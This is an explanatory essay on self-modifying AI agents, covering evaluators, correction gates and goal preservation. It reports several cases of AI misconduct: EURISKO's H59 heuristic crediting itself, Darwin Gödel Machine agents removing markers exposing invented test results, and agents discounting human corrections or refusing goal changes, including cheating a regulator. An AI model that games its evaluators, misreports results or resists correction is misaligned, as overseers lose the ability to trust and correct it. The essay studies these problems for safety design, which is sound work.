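In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied more than 25,000 runs, including successful ones, by agents working on scientific tasks. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, which newer models have since overtaken. They ignored some evidence in 68% of the reasoning records and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%. They ignored evidence more often in routine workflows (82%) than in tasks that called for testing hypotheses (60%), so some of the ignored evidence may not have mattered.

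One reason agents disregard evidence is that they already have an answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports an experiment that reversed the evidence in scientific datasets. Agents followed the reversed evidence in 58% of runs, and in 93% when meaningless codes replaced the gene names. The agents could evidently read the data, but what they knew about the genes had overridden it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) found something similar in a simulated household, where agents that neglected an observation had already formed a strong, false belief about what their action would do.

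Relying on prior knowledge can be correct, since a Bayesian agent should hesitate when one set of data contradicts a well-established finding. But Bayes' rule counts the prior only once. An agent that lets its prior affect how it reads the data, and then combines the two, counts the prior twice. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave agents identical numbers with different descriptions of what the numbers represented. The agents more often reached a positive conclusion when they already thought it likely, and some also chose different analyses and judged the same evidence differently depending on the description.

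An agent that dropped every belief its own review rejected would sometimes drop correct ones. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) describes an agent that correctly infers that some software has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but it does not identify an error, and this time the warning is misleading. Agolli points out that an evaluator's overall record does not show how reliable it is when it disagrees with the agent. Rewarding the agent for agreeing with its own reviews does not solve this, because the agent may learn to approve whatever it believes.

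### The parts of a learner

Missing hypotheses and unused observations are faults in how an agent learns, and a self-modifying agent can change that as well. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, divide such an agent into five parts, which are easy to find in the warehouse:

| Part | What it covers | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Hypotheses the agent can represent | The shelf strengths it considers |
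| A | Update algorithm | The rule that discards late reports |
| M | Acceptance of edits | A rule that keeps any edit that raises parcels per hour |
| S | Memory | Stored trip times |
| R | Reward interface | The count of shelved parcels |

They argue that current safety methods mostly act on R, by training on human preferences, or on S, by monitoring. An agent that can edit H, A and M can keep behaving well while corrections gradually lose their effect on it.

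### How much a learner can afford to consider

Considering more hypotheses might help an agent avoid failures like the one with the 350-kilogram hypothesis, but it also requires more data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) used this requirement in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* to work out when an agent that keeps editing itself can still learn.

The VC dimension of a set of hypotheses measures its capacity. It is the largest number of cases that the hypotheses can sort into two groups in every possible way. Rules of the form "the shelf sags above k kilograms" have a capacity of 1, because for any single load one such rule predicts a sag and another does not, but no such rule predicts a sag at 200 kilograms and none at 300. Rules based on the sign of a polynomial of degree d are more flexible and have a capacity of d + 1.

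Up to a constant and some smaller factors, the number of examples that is enough for learning is

m ≈ (K + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where K is the capacity, ε is how far the learner's error rate may exceed that of the best hypothesis in the set, and δ is the chance of doing worse than this. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives about 1,600 examples for a capacity of 1, 5,200 for 10 and 41,000 for 100. The constant would change all three figures by the same factor.

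Suppose the agent predicts sags with a polynomial and raises the polynomial's degree whenever doing so increases the agent's utility. A higher degree fits the existing records at least as well, so an agent rewarded for fit has little reason to stop. By the same rough count, 5,000 records are nearly enough for degree 9 and far too few for degree 99. The agent's score on its records keeps improving while its predictions about new loads become less reliable.

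Their theorem concerns the guarantee that, for any distribution of data, a learner with enough examples will probably come close to the best hypothesis available. For a self-modifying agent, this guarantee holds if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity of everything its edits could lead it to consider. Limiting each set of hypotheses separately is not enough, because an agent that can move between infinitely many sets may have unlimited capacity overall, even if each set contains a single hypothesis and so has a capacity of zero.

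An edit can raise an agent's utility now and destroy the conditions for learning later, a conflict that Wang, Dorchen and Jin call the utility–learning tension. In their model, an agent accepts an edit if it can prove an immediate gain. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine instead counts all future reward, so a loss of learning would weigh against an edit, provided the machine's axioms allowed it to predict the loss.

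The theorem is less alarming than it may sound. The proof that an agent would actually pass the limit assumes that its utility includes a bonus for capacity itself and that it can always find an edit that increases it. Many agents would have no such bonus. Passing the limit also removes only a worst-case guarantee, and the paper acknowledges that modern neural networks often learn far better than such bounds predict.

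### Damage that does not show

A faulty update rule can be harder to notice than excess capacity, because the rule also affects the evidence that could reveal the fault. Suppose that of 100 trips down one aisle, 80 take 4 minutes, while the other 20 get stuck, take 14 minutes and are reported late. The true average is 6 minutes, but the agent discards the late reports and learns 4. This estimate perfectly matches its stored trip times. If crowding increases and 40 trips get stuck, the true average rises to 8 minutes, but the agent still estimates 4 and its stored times still match.

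Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) describe a similar problem with corrections. Their agent's update algorithm assigns one weight to task reward and another to human correction. The agent might accept edits that lower the weight on correction because corrections interfere with its score. If ten edits each halve that weight, a correction has about a thousandth of its original effect. The agent still updates and improves at its task. Telling it to restore the weight does not help much, because that instruction is also a correction.

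They illustrate this with a small synthetic study in which two copies of a model learned the same classification task. One copy stopped training once the total size of its learning steps reached a limit, and the other continued. Both then received the same limited correction.

| Measure | Stopped at the limit | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Total step size | 2.40 | 5.76 |
| Accuracy on familiar data | 0.917 | 0.915 |
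| Accuracy on shifted data | 0.369 | 0.370 |
| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Gain from the correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |

Accuracy barely differed between the two copies, but the gap between test and training loss nearly doubled and the gain from the correction fell by about 12%. Both of these differences are smaller than the spread in the measurements. Also, neither copy edited its own learning rule; one trained for longer. The study shows what hidden damage might look like, but it is weak evidence that self-modification causes it.

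There is better evidence that a model can lose the ability to learn without an obvious sign. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models of 5 to 314 million parameters on repeated cycles of eight languages. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, to measure how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy. Every model eventually got slower at learning Vietnamese, although the effect was fairly small. The two smallest models began to decline after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh.

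The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models, measuring the size of the parameters, the share of nearly inactive units and the spread of the models' attention, but none of these tracked the decline in every model. Even with full access to its own parameters, a self-modifying agent could not have relied on reading them to find this damage and would have had to try learning something new.

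### Accepting only edits that preserve learning

Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose that an agent should accept an edit only if it passes two tests, or gates. In the 2025 version, the first gate requires the error rate on separate validation data to fall by at least 2e + τ, where e is the largest likely error in each measurement and τ is the improvement required. With e = 0.02 and τ = 0.01, a fall from 0.30 to 0.25 is just enough, because even if both measurements were off by 0.02 in the edit's favor, the true error rate would still have fallen by 0.01, from 0.28 to 0.27. The second gate keeps the agent's hypotheses within a fixed set whose capacity suits the amount of data.

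The capacity gate would stop the runaway polynomial but not an edit that lowers the weight on corrections, because that edit leaves the hypotheses unchanged. The 2026 version therefore adds a direct test of learning. The agent or its overseer applies a fixed batch of corrections to the edited agent and rejects the edit if the corrections no longer have enough effect on its wider behaviour. This resembles the Vietnamese test and has a similar limitation, since an agent that still learns from corrections about shelf strength might have stopped learning from corrections about injuries.

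The gates do worse with the late reports. If the validation data have passed through the same update rule, they contain only quick trips. A repaired rule that estimates 6 minutes will fit them worse than the faulty rule that estimates 4, so the first gate will reject the repair. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the validation data are drawn independently from the real distribution. In the warehouse, that would mean taking trip times straight from the robots' clocks.

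A cap on capacity can also exclude the true hypothesis, as when the agent considered only 350 and 400 kilograms. Wang, Dorchen and Jin raise the cap as data accumulate, which helps if the true hypothesis was excluded because it is complicated, but not if it is simple and nobody thought to include it.

In practice, separate validation data catch bad edits. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own neural network overnight. One night, it completed more tasks in its own small tests after an edit, but a run on 256 reserved tasks did not confirm the gain. Without that run, the agent would have adopted the edit. This supports only the first gate, because the reserved tasks measured how well the agent performed, not whether it could still learn.

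Both gates are part of M, the component that accepts edits, and the agent may be able to edit M too. The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot change the gates, or can change them only in ways that keep the same limits. Otherwise, the agent has a reason to loosen any gate that lowers its score. One lineage of Darwin Gödel Machine agents did something similar when it removed the markers that exposed invented test results.

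## Whether correction needs a separate evaluator

A gate that decides which edits to accept can be wrong, as when the warehouse gate rejects a repair to the update rule. The designer could add an auditor, a program that compares the gate's verdicts with how the accepted edits later turned out. But the auditor may also contain a mistake, so it needs its own auditor, and so on without end. If the designer stops adding auditors, the last one's errors remain.

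The same regress arises for beliefs. Someone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow can point to thousands of past sunrises, but then has to explain why the future should resemble the past. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky traces this justification back to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts. People trust the razor because it has worked before, but that again assumes the future will resemble the past.

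A designer can protect one evaluator from the rest of the agent, put the evaluator outside the agent, or have the agent's parts check one another, with no part exempt.

### EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic

Douglas Lenat had to choose among these options when a program he built at Stanford began to corrupt its own evaluations. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes the program, which searched for new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb) in fields such as number theory, chip design and a war game about fleets of spaceships.

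EURISKO stored each concept as a record with labelled slots. One slot held the concept's Worth, a number from 0 to 1000, and another named its creator, either a person or a heuristic. In the war game, the program designed fleets and simulated battles between them. Energy guns began with a Worth of 500. Heavy armour made ships immune to them, so fleets that relied on these guns lost, and the guns' Worth fell to 100.

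EURISKO stored heuristics in the same way, so it could apply them to one another, sometimes with good results. One heuristic, H12, had a test with several conditions joined by "and". EURISKO created a more general variant by replacing "and" with "or". The variant passed its first test of relevance much more often but turned out to be relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Most of the new heuristics were probably too sweeping, so the program followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept two, one in a modified form.

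Another heuristic, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but at first he couldn't see why it scored so highly. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that it did nothing else of use.

Giving a high Worth to heuristics that made valuable discoveries was reasonable, but it relied on the creator slots being accurate, and any heuristic could write in them. Lenat found false entries hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could change any safeguard he added. He finally put a small amount of code at a protected "meta-level" that the rest of the program could not modify.

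A second bug needed no such protection because it removed itself. In what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", EURISKO produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. This was a bad standard, but the heuristic was itself machine-made, and by luck EURISKO eliminated it among the first. If the program had started with its oldest heuristics, it would have deleted every useful one it had made before reaching this one.

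### What protection leaves uncorrected

There is a good practical case for protecting code that a program cannot edit competently. Lenat originally made EURISKO's control code editable so that the program could improve it, but EURISKO's changes always caused bugs.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, agrees that sealing off the goal system worked for EURISKO and thinks it would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but not in the long term. One reason to doubt that it would work in the long term is that it prevents the AI from repairing the sealed code as well as from sabotaging it. Any mistakes in EURISKO's code when Lenat sealed it would remain until he found them himself.

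Yudkowsky would replace the seal with the agent's own knowledge that changes to its goal system are likely to do harm. An agent that cannot predict the result of such a change should then leave the goal system alone. As its predictions improve, it can start making changes whose results it can foresee. But the agent has to judge how well it can predict, and this judgement may be wrong too. Yudkowsky thinks, however, that imposing rules from outside also leads to a regress, because inhibitions need meta-inhibitions to protect them, and perhaps meta-meta-inhibitions as well.

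Designers still use protected evaluators. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), the improvement procedure can change a robot's model, the software around the model, and the procedure itself, but it cannot read, train on or modify the evaluator, which is a set of tasks with a scoring criterion. Blocking modification alone would not be enough, since a procedure that could read the test tasks could prepare the robot for only those tasks.

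A fixed test also locks in someone's choice of what to measure. The University of Cambridge's *Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (2026) describes two new coding benchmarks that rank two leading models differently. GPT-5.5 does better on DeepSWE, which uses rewritten tasks that models cannot have memorised. Claude does better on FrontierCode, which tests whether the code is good enough to merge into a project. An agent that improved itself under either benchmark would adopt that benchmark's standard for good code. The Cambridge group also found that a long search stalled when they kept the evaluation procedure fixed.

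*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) takes a middle course by replacing its evaluators at intervals. Each evaluator stays fixed between checkpoints, so the agents compete under stable rules. At a checkpoint, the system compares the current evaluator with challengers on reserved examples with objective or human labels. It can also reward a challenger for rejecting outputs that an earlier evaluator wrongly accepted. This process can replace a flawed evaluator, but it leaves the labels unchanged. If the people who labelled a set of parcels never looked underneath them, the system will favour evaluators that overlook crushed undersides.

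### A judge outside the agent

EURISKO also had an outside judge. After about every twelve hours of machine time, Lenat reviewed its results, removed heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarded those he liked. When the program's fleet won a national tournament in 1981, he credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO. An outside judge can correct errors that the program cannot, but even Lenat misjudged H59 until he monitored what it was doing.

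Agents built on language models often have no separate evaluator and judge their own progress. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested how well this works on an open-ended task in which simulated users determined success. The agent made one change per cycle, and the researchers varied only how the system decided whether to keep it.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. When the agent itself judged which changes to keep, the system kept every change and its results fell 19% from their best level.

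A separate judge model was not much better. It read the agent's whole product, each change to it and its own earlier verdicts. It rejected 38% of the real improvements, and 44% of the changes it accepted had made the result worse. On another task, where the product itself showed whether the agent had succeeded, the same judge never mistook stagnation for progress.

The problem was therefore the information available to the judge. An evaluator that measured the simulated users' behaviour led to better results than the agent's own verdicts did. Sharing the measurements with the agent made little difference. The average result was 113 when the agent also received them and 110 when the evaluator only accepted or rejected each change. This was a small pilot, so the exact figures may not hold for other models and tasks.

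### Checks with no part exempt

An outside measurement can also be wrong. The robots' clocks may run slow, and the people who inspect the clocks may misread them. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, who can replace any plank but have to stand on the others while they do it.

Yudkowsky gives much the same answer to the regress. He examines even Occam's razor and his own brain, using the brain and methods he currently has, since he has no others. If one of his principles then looks faulty, he changes it and examines everything again with the improved set.

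The warehouse agent could do this with three sources of trip times: its stored reports, the robots' clocks and a camera at the loading dock. If the clocks and the camera both give an average of 6 minutes while the stored reports give 4, the agent has reason to suspect the reports and the rule that collects them. Next month, the camera and the reports might show that a clock is slow. The agent can use each source to check the others, so none of them needs a permanent evaluator above it.

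The agreement between the camera and the clocks is evidence because each responds to actual trips. This answers the obvious objection that relying on their agreement is circular. Yudkowsky imagines a sheet of paper that says everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The two claims support each other perfectly but are absurd. He considers the sheet worthless because there is no plausible explanation of how it could have come to match the world. There is such an explanation for a brain that evolved by making predictions and surviving the results.

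Yudkowsky also imagines minds that expect frequent events to stop happening. When asked why they keep using a rule that always fails, they reply that it has never worked before. He admits he has no formal test for telling good loops from bad ones and relies on common sense. Mutual checking can therefore correct an agent whose methods already work fairly well, but it may not correct one whose methods are all bad.

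### How much a second check adds

Mutual checking is more useful when the checks fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss 20% of failures and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of failures.

Now suppose that half of each check's misses have a shared cause. For example, both checks might use the same stored trip times, so neither can detect a problem that affects only the late trips. Out of 1,000 failures, both checks miss 100 because of the shared cause. Each check also misses 100 of the other 900, or one in nine. If those misses are independent, about 11 of them overlap, so both checks miss about 111 of the 1,000 failures, or 11%.

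In general, if each of n checks misses a share p of failures, and a shared cause accounts for a share c, the share that they all miss is

c + (1 − c) × ((p − c) / (1 − c))ⁿ

| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared cause of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

Adding more checks that share this cause never brings the share of failures missed by all of them below 10%. A less accurate check helps more if it does not share the cause. For example, if a third check missed 40% of failures, independently of the other two, all three would miss 0.4 × 11.1% = 4.4%.

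Extra checks also raise more false alarms. If two independent checks each give a false alarm on 5% of normal days, at least one will do so on 9.75% of normal days.

### Checks that agents write for themselves

An agent that writes checks for its own program may overlook the same problems in both. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, measured how often such checks miss failures in five task domains, using agents built on up to seven models. Each agent wrote a program for a task, ran it, studied its failures and revised it over several rounds. The finished program then ran without the agent. Some program formats required the agent to write runtime checks, which tested at every step whether the program's assumptions still held.

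The researchers then changed the environment but kept the task possible. They counted a failure when a program kept less than half its original score, and a miss when its checks raised an alarm in fewer than half the test episodes. The table shows the misses for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and, for comparison, a simple rule that raises an alarm when successes fall below half their usual number.

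| Domain | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 55% | 9% |
| Adding and removing computer servers | 64% | 8% |
| AppWorld (compiling a daily report from apps) | 89% | not available |
| Craftax (survival game) | 0 of 8 failures | 25% |

Codex could usually repair these failures. The researchers called it back without telling it what had changed, and it repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm, all 37 in the server task and all 55 in AppWorld. But the failures continued if nothing called it. In simulated ten-day runs of Seaquest, failing programs kept 35% of their normal value without a call and 46% when their own checks could call Codex. A monitor built from records of normal runs raised this to 81%. Replacing Codex with a perfect repairer would have added only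 about one percentage point to the 46% achieved with the programs' own checks.

In one of the Seaquest programs, a check missed an obvious failure. The player's submarine has to rescue divers, and the program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. After a change that made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test and raised no alarm, even though rescues had fallen to zero.

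When Cao and colleagues kept the programs the same and added checks on 32 randomly chosen statistics from the run records, the share of missed failures in Seaquest fell to 4%. The records contained evidence that the original checks did not use. This does not show that agents would find the right statistics by themselves, since the researchers supplied the list to choose from. Asking Codex to watch everything did not work either, because its monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of normal episodes.

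Adding a paragraph that told Codex that only a failed check would call it back did work. In new sets of programs, misses fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. All 16 new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit, which none of the programs written without the paragraph had done. An AppWorld program cannot directly verify that its report is correct, so Codex had its programs compare answers from independent requests to the apps. This is the same idea as comparing the robots' clocks with the camera.

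The researchers had predicted that Codex would keep missing failures, so the size of the effect surprised them. The effect did not extend to the three open models they tested in AppWorld, which still missed 84%, 87% and 100% of failures after reading the same paragraph. Some of the other figures rest on few cases. The Kangaroo result, for example, comes from 22 failures of six programs. The AppWorld result is firmer because it held for 16 new programs.

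Codex wrote the task programs, the poor checks and the good checks without a separate faculty for judging. It did need to know what the checks were for, and that knowledge led it to examine the right records. The open models' results suggest that knowing the purpose helps only an agent with enough skill to act on it. Selection may also matter, because the improvement process kept new versions for their task scores and never for noticing failures. The study did not test rewarding both.

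### An evaluative function without a separate faculty

Every correction in these cases involved comparing a result with a standard and reporting a mismatch. A separate evaluator, a part of the agent that only judges, is just one way to do this. In EURISKO, ordinary heuristics and records of their performance were enough to expose the bad variant of H12.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point with the example of an AI about to drop a refrigerator out of a window. To recognise the mistake, the AI needs to know that heavy objects fall and can injure people, predict what will happen this time, and realise that dropping a refrigerator calls for more checking than opening a bottle of Coke. The AI also uses most of this knowledge for other purposes. He suggests running quick local checks while making a plan and a wider check before carrying it out. The same system can do both at different times.

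A separate evaluator becomes important when the thing it judges can alter the evidence. H59 wrote itself into the discovery records, and some Darwin Gödel Machine agents removed the markers that would have exposed invented test results. In both cases, the designers had reason to protect the records and the code that reads them from modification. But Park and Choi's experiment shows that a separate judge is not enough if it lacks access to the relevant facts.

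Separating the evaluator from the agent or giving it better evidence does not change the standard it applies. A protected evaluator with accurate clocks and two independent cameras could catch the warehouse agent skipping a shelf or taking a slow route. But if it measured only parcels per hour, it would still rate highly the fast driving that injures people.

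## Why an agent with a fixed goal finds no error in it

Suppose a safety inspector asks the warehouse agent to adopt a new goal that counts injuries as well as parcels. The agent correctly predicts that it would then drive the robots more carefully and shelve 118 parcels an hour instead of 130. It can judge the edit only by its current goal, which is parcels per hour. The edit would reduce output by 12 parcels an hour, so the agent refuses.

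Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals like this. He calls the tendency a drive, by which he means that it will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. The agent chooses the action that it expects to produce the most utility, as measured by its present utility function.
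2. Its later actions will depend on the utility function it has later.
3. An agent that pursues a different function will usually achieve less by the present one.
4. The agent can foresee this.
5. It therefore usually expects less utility from changing its function than from keeping it.
6. So it will usually keep its function and resist attempts to change it.

Keeping the goal is only a means of achieving it, so the argument doesn't require the agent to be attached to its goal. The argument works for almost any final goal, which makes goal preservation a standard example of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue some of the same means.

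An agent can still find something to repair if its goals conflict. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a transcript of a talk by Omohundro, gives the example of a chess-playing system that people also want to play checkers. It has to decide which game to play and how to weigh the two. Omohundro expects such a system to clarify its goals and express them as a utility function. This makes the goals consistent, but it does not test whether the weights are right. Once the system has a utility function, the six steps apply to it.

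### An agent asked to give up one of three goals

In 2001, Yudkowsky described an AI with three final goals, G1, G2 and G3, whose programmers want to remove G3. If the AI refuses, its future self will pursue all three, so it predicts that all three of its current goals will be fulfilled. If it agrees, its future self will pursue only G1 and G2, so it predicts that only two will be fulfilled. The AI therefore refuses.

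These figures assume that the AI achieves every goal it pursues and no others. Suppose instead that it has a 0.9 chance of achieving each of the three goals, so it expects to achieve 2.7 of them. If it dropped G3, it could put more effort into the other two and raise the chance of each to 0.95, and G3 might still have a 0.1 chance of happening anyway. It would then expect only 2.0 of the three goals to be achieved, so it still refuses to drop G3.

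If another agent were already working on G3 with a 0.85 chance of success, the total would be 2.75, and dropping G3 would look slightly better than working on it. But the AI could get the same benefit by keeping G3 and leaving the work to the other agent. It could then resume the work if the other agent failed, which an AI without G3 would have no reason to do.

Yudkowsky contrasts G3 with a subgoal, such as the wish to give penicillin, which depends on a prediction. The AI can even approve in advance a rule for dropping the subgoal if evidence refutes that prediction. G3 does not depend on such a prediction, so evidence cannot refute it. As a remedy, Yudkowsky proposes making the AI uncertain about its final goals, but in this example those goals are correct by definition.

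### Three ways to judge a change of goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument mathematically and shows that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

At each step in the model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. The environment then returns an observation. Utility at each step is between 0 and 1 and depends on the history of actions and observations so far. It is multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step it lies in the future, so the total cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. A policy is a rule that picks an action after any history.

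Write h₁, h₂ and so on for the history up to each step, and u₁, u₂ and so on for the utility function the agent has at each step. A *hedonistic* agent judges each step by the function it will have afterwards, so at the start it maximises the expected value of

u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

The other two kinds judge every step by the function they have now:

u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

An *ignorant* agent predicts the histories by assuming that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, however it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent predicts that if it changes its goal, it will act on the new one.

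| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later actions to follow | Attitude to changing its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Its present or future policy | In favour |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its future policy | Opposed, unless the change is harmless |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference between hedonistic and realistic agents with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent types the command because every future position will then have the highest possible utility. A realistic agent keeps playing chess because it predicts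 that the command would make it stop trying to win, which is bad according to its current utility function.

### The theorems and their proofs

Theorem 14 covers the hedonistic agent. Let u′ be the utility function that gives 1 to every history, and let π′ be a policy that always chooses u′ as the next utility function. Then for any policy π and any history h,

V_hedonistic(π, h) ≤ V_hedonistic(π′, h)

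where V is the expected total utility from then on. In words, no policy is better for a hedonistic agent than giving itself a goal that anything satisfies. The proof is short. No step can be worth more than 1, so no policy can score more than 1/(1 − γ). The policy π′ gets 1 at every step and so scores exactly that, whatever it does in the world.

The ignorant agent, by contrast, leaves the effects of changing its future policy out of its forecast. According to Theorem 15, such a change makes no difference to the value the agent calculates. It therefore has no reason either to damage itself or to avoid doing so.

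Theorem 16 is the formal version of goal preservation. Let Q₁(h, a) be the expected total utility of taking action a after history h, measured by the original function u₁ and including the effects of any self-modification. Suppose the agent's first policy, π₁, is optimal by this measure. Then for every later policy π_t that the agent gives itself, and every history h that its own choices can lead to,

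Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

No matter how many times the agent has rewritten itself, its next action serves its original goal exactly as well as the action its original policy would have chosen.

The proof is by induction. The first policy acts optimally by assumption. Now suppose the version at step t also acts optimally, and consider a successor that would act badly after some possible observation. For example, a new version of the warehouse agent might match the original except that it loses five parcels whenever an aisle is blocked. If aisles are blocked 1% of the time, choosing this successor would lose 0.05 parcels on average. The agent could avoid that loss by handing over to its original policy, so choosing the worse successor would contradict the supposition that the version at step t acts optimally. Its successor must therefore act optimally too, and by the same argument so must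 every later version.

The agent may still rewrite itself in ways that leave its choices equally good. Bill Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Theorem 16 shows that no optimal policy makes harmful changes.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agent always finds the best action and never settles for one that is slightly worse.
- It knows what each change to itself would do.
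- It gives every possible observation some probability, so it cannot ignore a successor's bad behaviour in unlikely cases.
- Its utility depends on what happens in the world and not on whether it has modified itself, and the environment does not react to its modifications.
- Nobody else can change its utility function.

The theorem also does not rule out one kind of cheating. A realistic chess player won't change its goal of getting reward, but it might alter the chess program to send high rewards for lost games.

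### Good and bad repairs look the same

Everitt and colleagues measure the agent's performance by u₁, which implicitly assumes that u₁ is what its designers wanted. The proof does not depend on this assumption, so it also holds for a goal that ignores injuries, and the realistic agent will defend that goal too.

The warehouse agent can compare two proposed edits to its goal. The first, a corruption, would make its utility function return 1 whatever happens, and the agent might then leave the robots idle and shelve nothing. The second, a repair, would add a penalty for injuries, and the agent would then shelve 118 parcels an hour. With no edit it shelves 130. The agent ranks the repair above the corruption, but it rejects both because it expects each to lower its output. To accept the repair and reject the corruption, it would need a measure other than parcels per hour.

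An agent with a fixed goal finds no error in it even when told what its designer meant. In a dialogue by Yudkowsky, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it decides to transform the universe into copies of him. He protests that this is not what he meant and asks it to revise its goals. The AI replies that a revision would make the universe less likely to end up full of copies. It understands that its goal differs from his intention, but it treats the difference as one more fact about the world, which has no importance under that goal.

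Everitt and colleagues list similar consequences for realistic agents. If designers find that they specified the utility function wrongly, the agent will resist correction. If an agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, the agent may modify itself to stop learning, because the future changes look like losses under its current function. It may also stop exploring its environment if exploration lowers its expected utility, which could leave it stuck with false beliefs.

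### When an agent has reason to change its goal

In a footnote to the three-goal example, Yudkowsky notes that if someone threatens to destroy an AI unless it changes its goals, changing them may best serve its current goals. Suppose a regulator who can read the warehouse agent's code will close the building next week unless the agent's stored goal counts injuries. The agent accepts the change, because 118 parcels an hour for years is more than 130 an hour for a week. This case breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, because the environment now reacts to the modification.

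Yudkowsky adds that the agent would do even better to cheat if it thought it could get away with it, so the regulator's threat is only as effective as its inspection. But if the agent really does change its goal, it will not change back even if the regulator closes down a year later, because it will be judging by the new goal and will have the usual reason to keep it.

An agent might also change its goal unprompted to influence others. If it came to hate giving in to blackmail more than it hated the threatened damage, and blackmailers could verify this, they would have little to gain by threatening it. In both cases the agent changes its goal to get better results by the standard of its original goal, not to correct an error. A regulator with bad intentions could use the same threat to make it adopt a worse goal.

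Omohundro's abstract mentions exceptional systems that will want to modify their utility functions. An obvious way to build one is to attach utility to the change itself. A designer could give the warehouse agent one point for each parcel and a million points for having, by Friday, a goal that counts injuries. The agent would make the edit, but the designer would already have to know that injuries were missing, and could have included them in the goal from the start.

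Everitt and colleagues point out that designers do not need to penalize a realistic agent for every change it makes to itself, and that doing so would block useful changes such as faster code.

### Agents that choose imperfectly

Real agents do not always find the best action. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, doubted that anyone could predict from first principles whether a complex system's goals would stay stable. He compared the arguments on both sides to the heuristic arguments people made about the stability of weather systems before Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known, in a message that Yudkowsky (2002) quoted in *Re: supergoal stability*.

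Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, later worked out what happens to Theorem 16 when the agent is slightly imperfect. They consider an agent that may choose any action whose expected utility is within a small amount ε of the best. If it can modify itself, its worst-case loss of future utility, seen from step t, is about

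min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it has reached 10, the most the agent could have achieved.

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. At the start, a loss of 1 at step 45 counts for only about 0.01, so the agent may choose a successor that will incur this loss, since it looks almost as good as the best one. An agent that could not modify itself would still have its original goal at step 45 and would then count the loss in full. The modified agent may by then have a different goal, under which it sees no loss.

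Tětek and colleagues also studied perfect optimisers whose defect was instead a slightly wrong utility function, inaccurate beliefs about the environment, or the wrong discount factor. These agents also lose utility, but their worst-case loss does not grow with time. If the utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, the loss is at most about 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same figures. Such an agent preserves its slightly wrong goal, so the goal gets no worse, but the agent has no reason to correct it.

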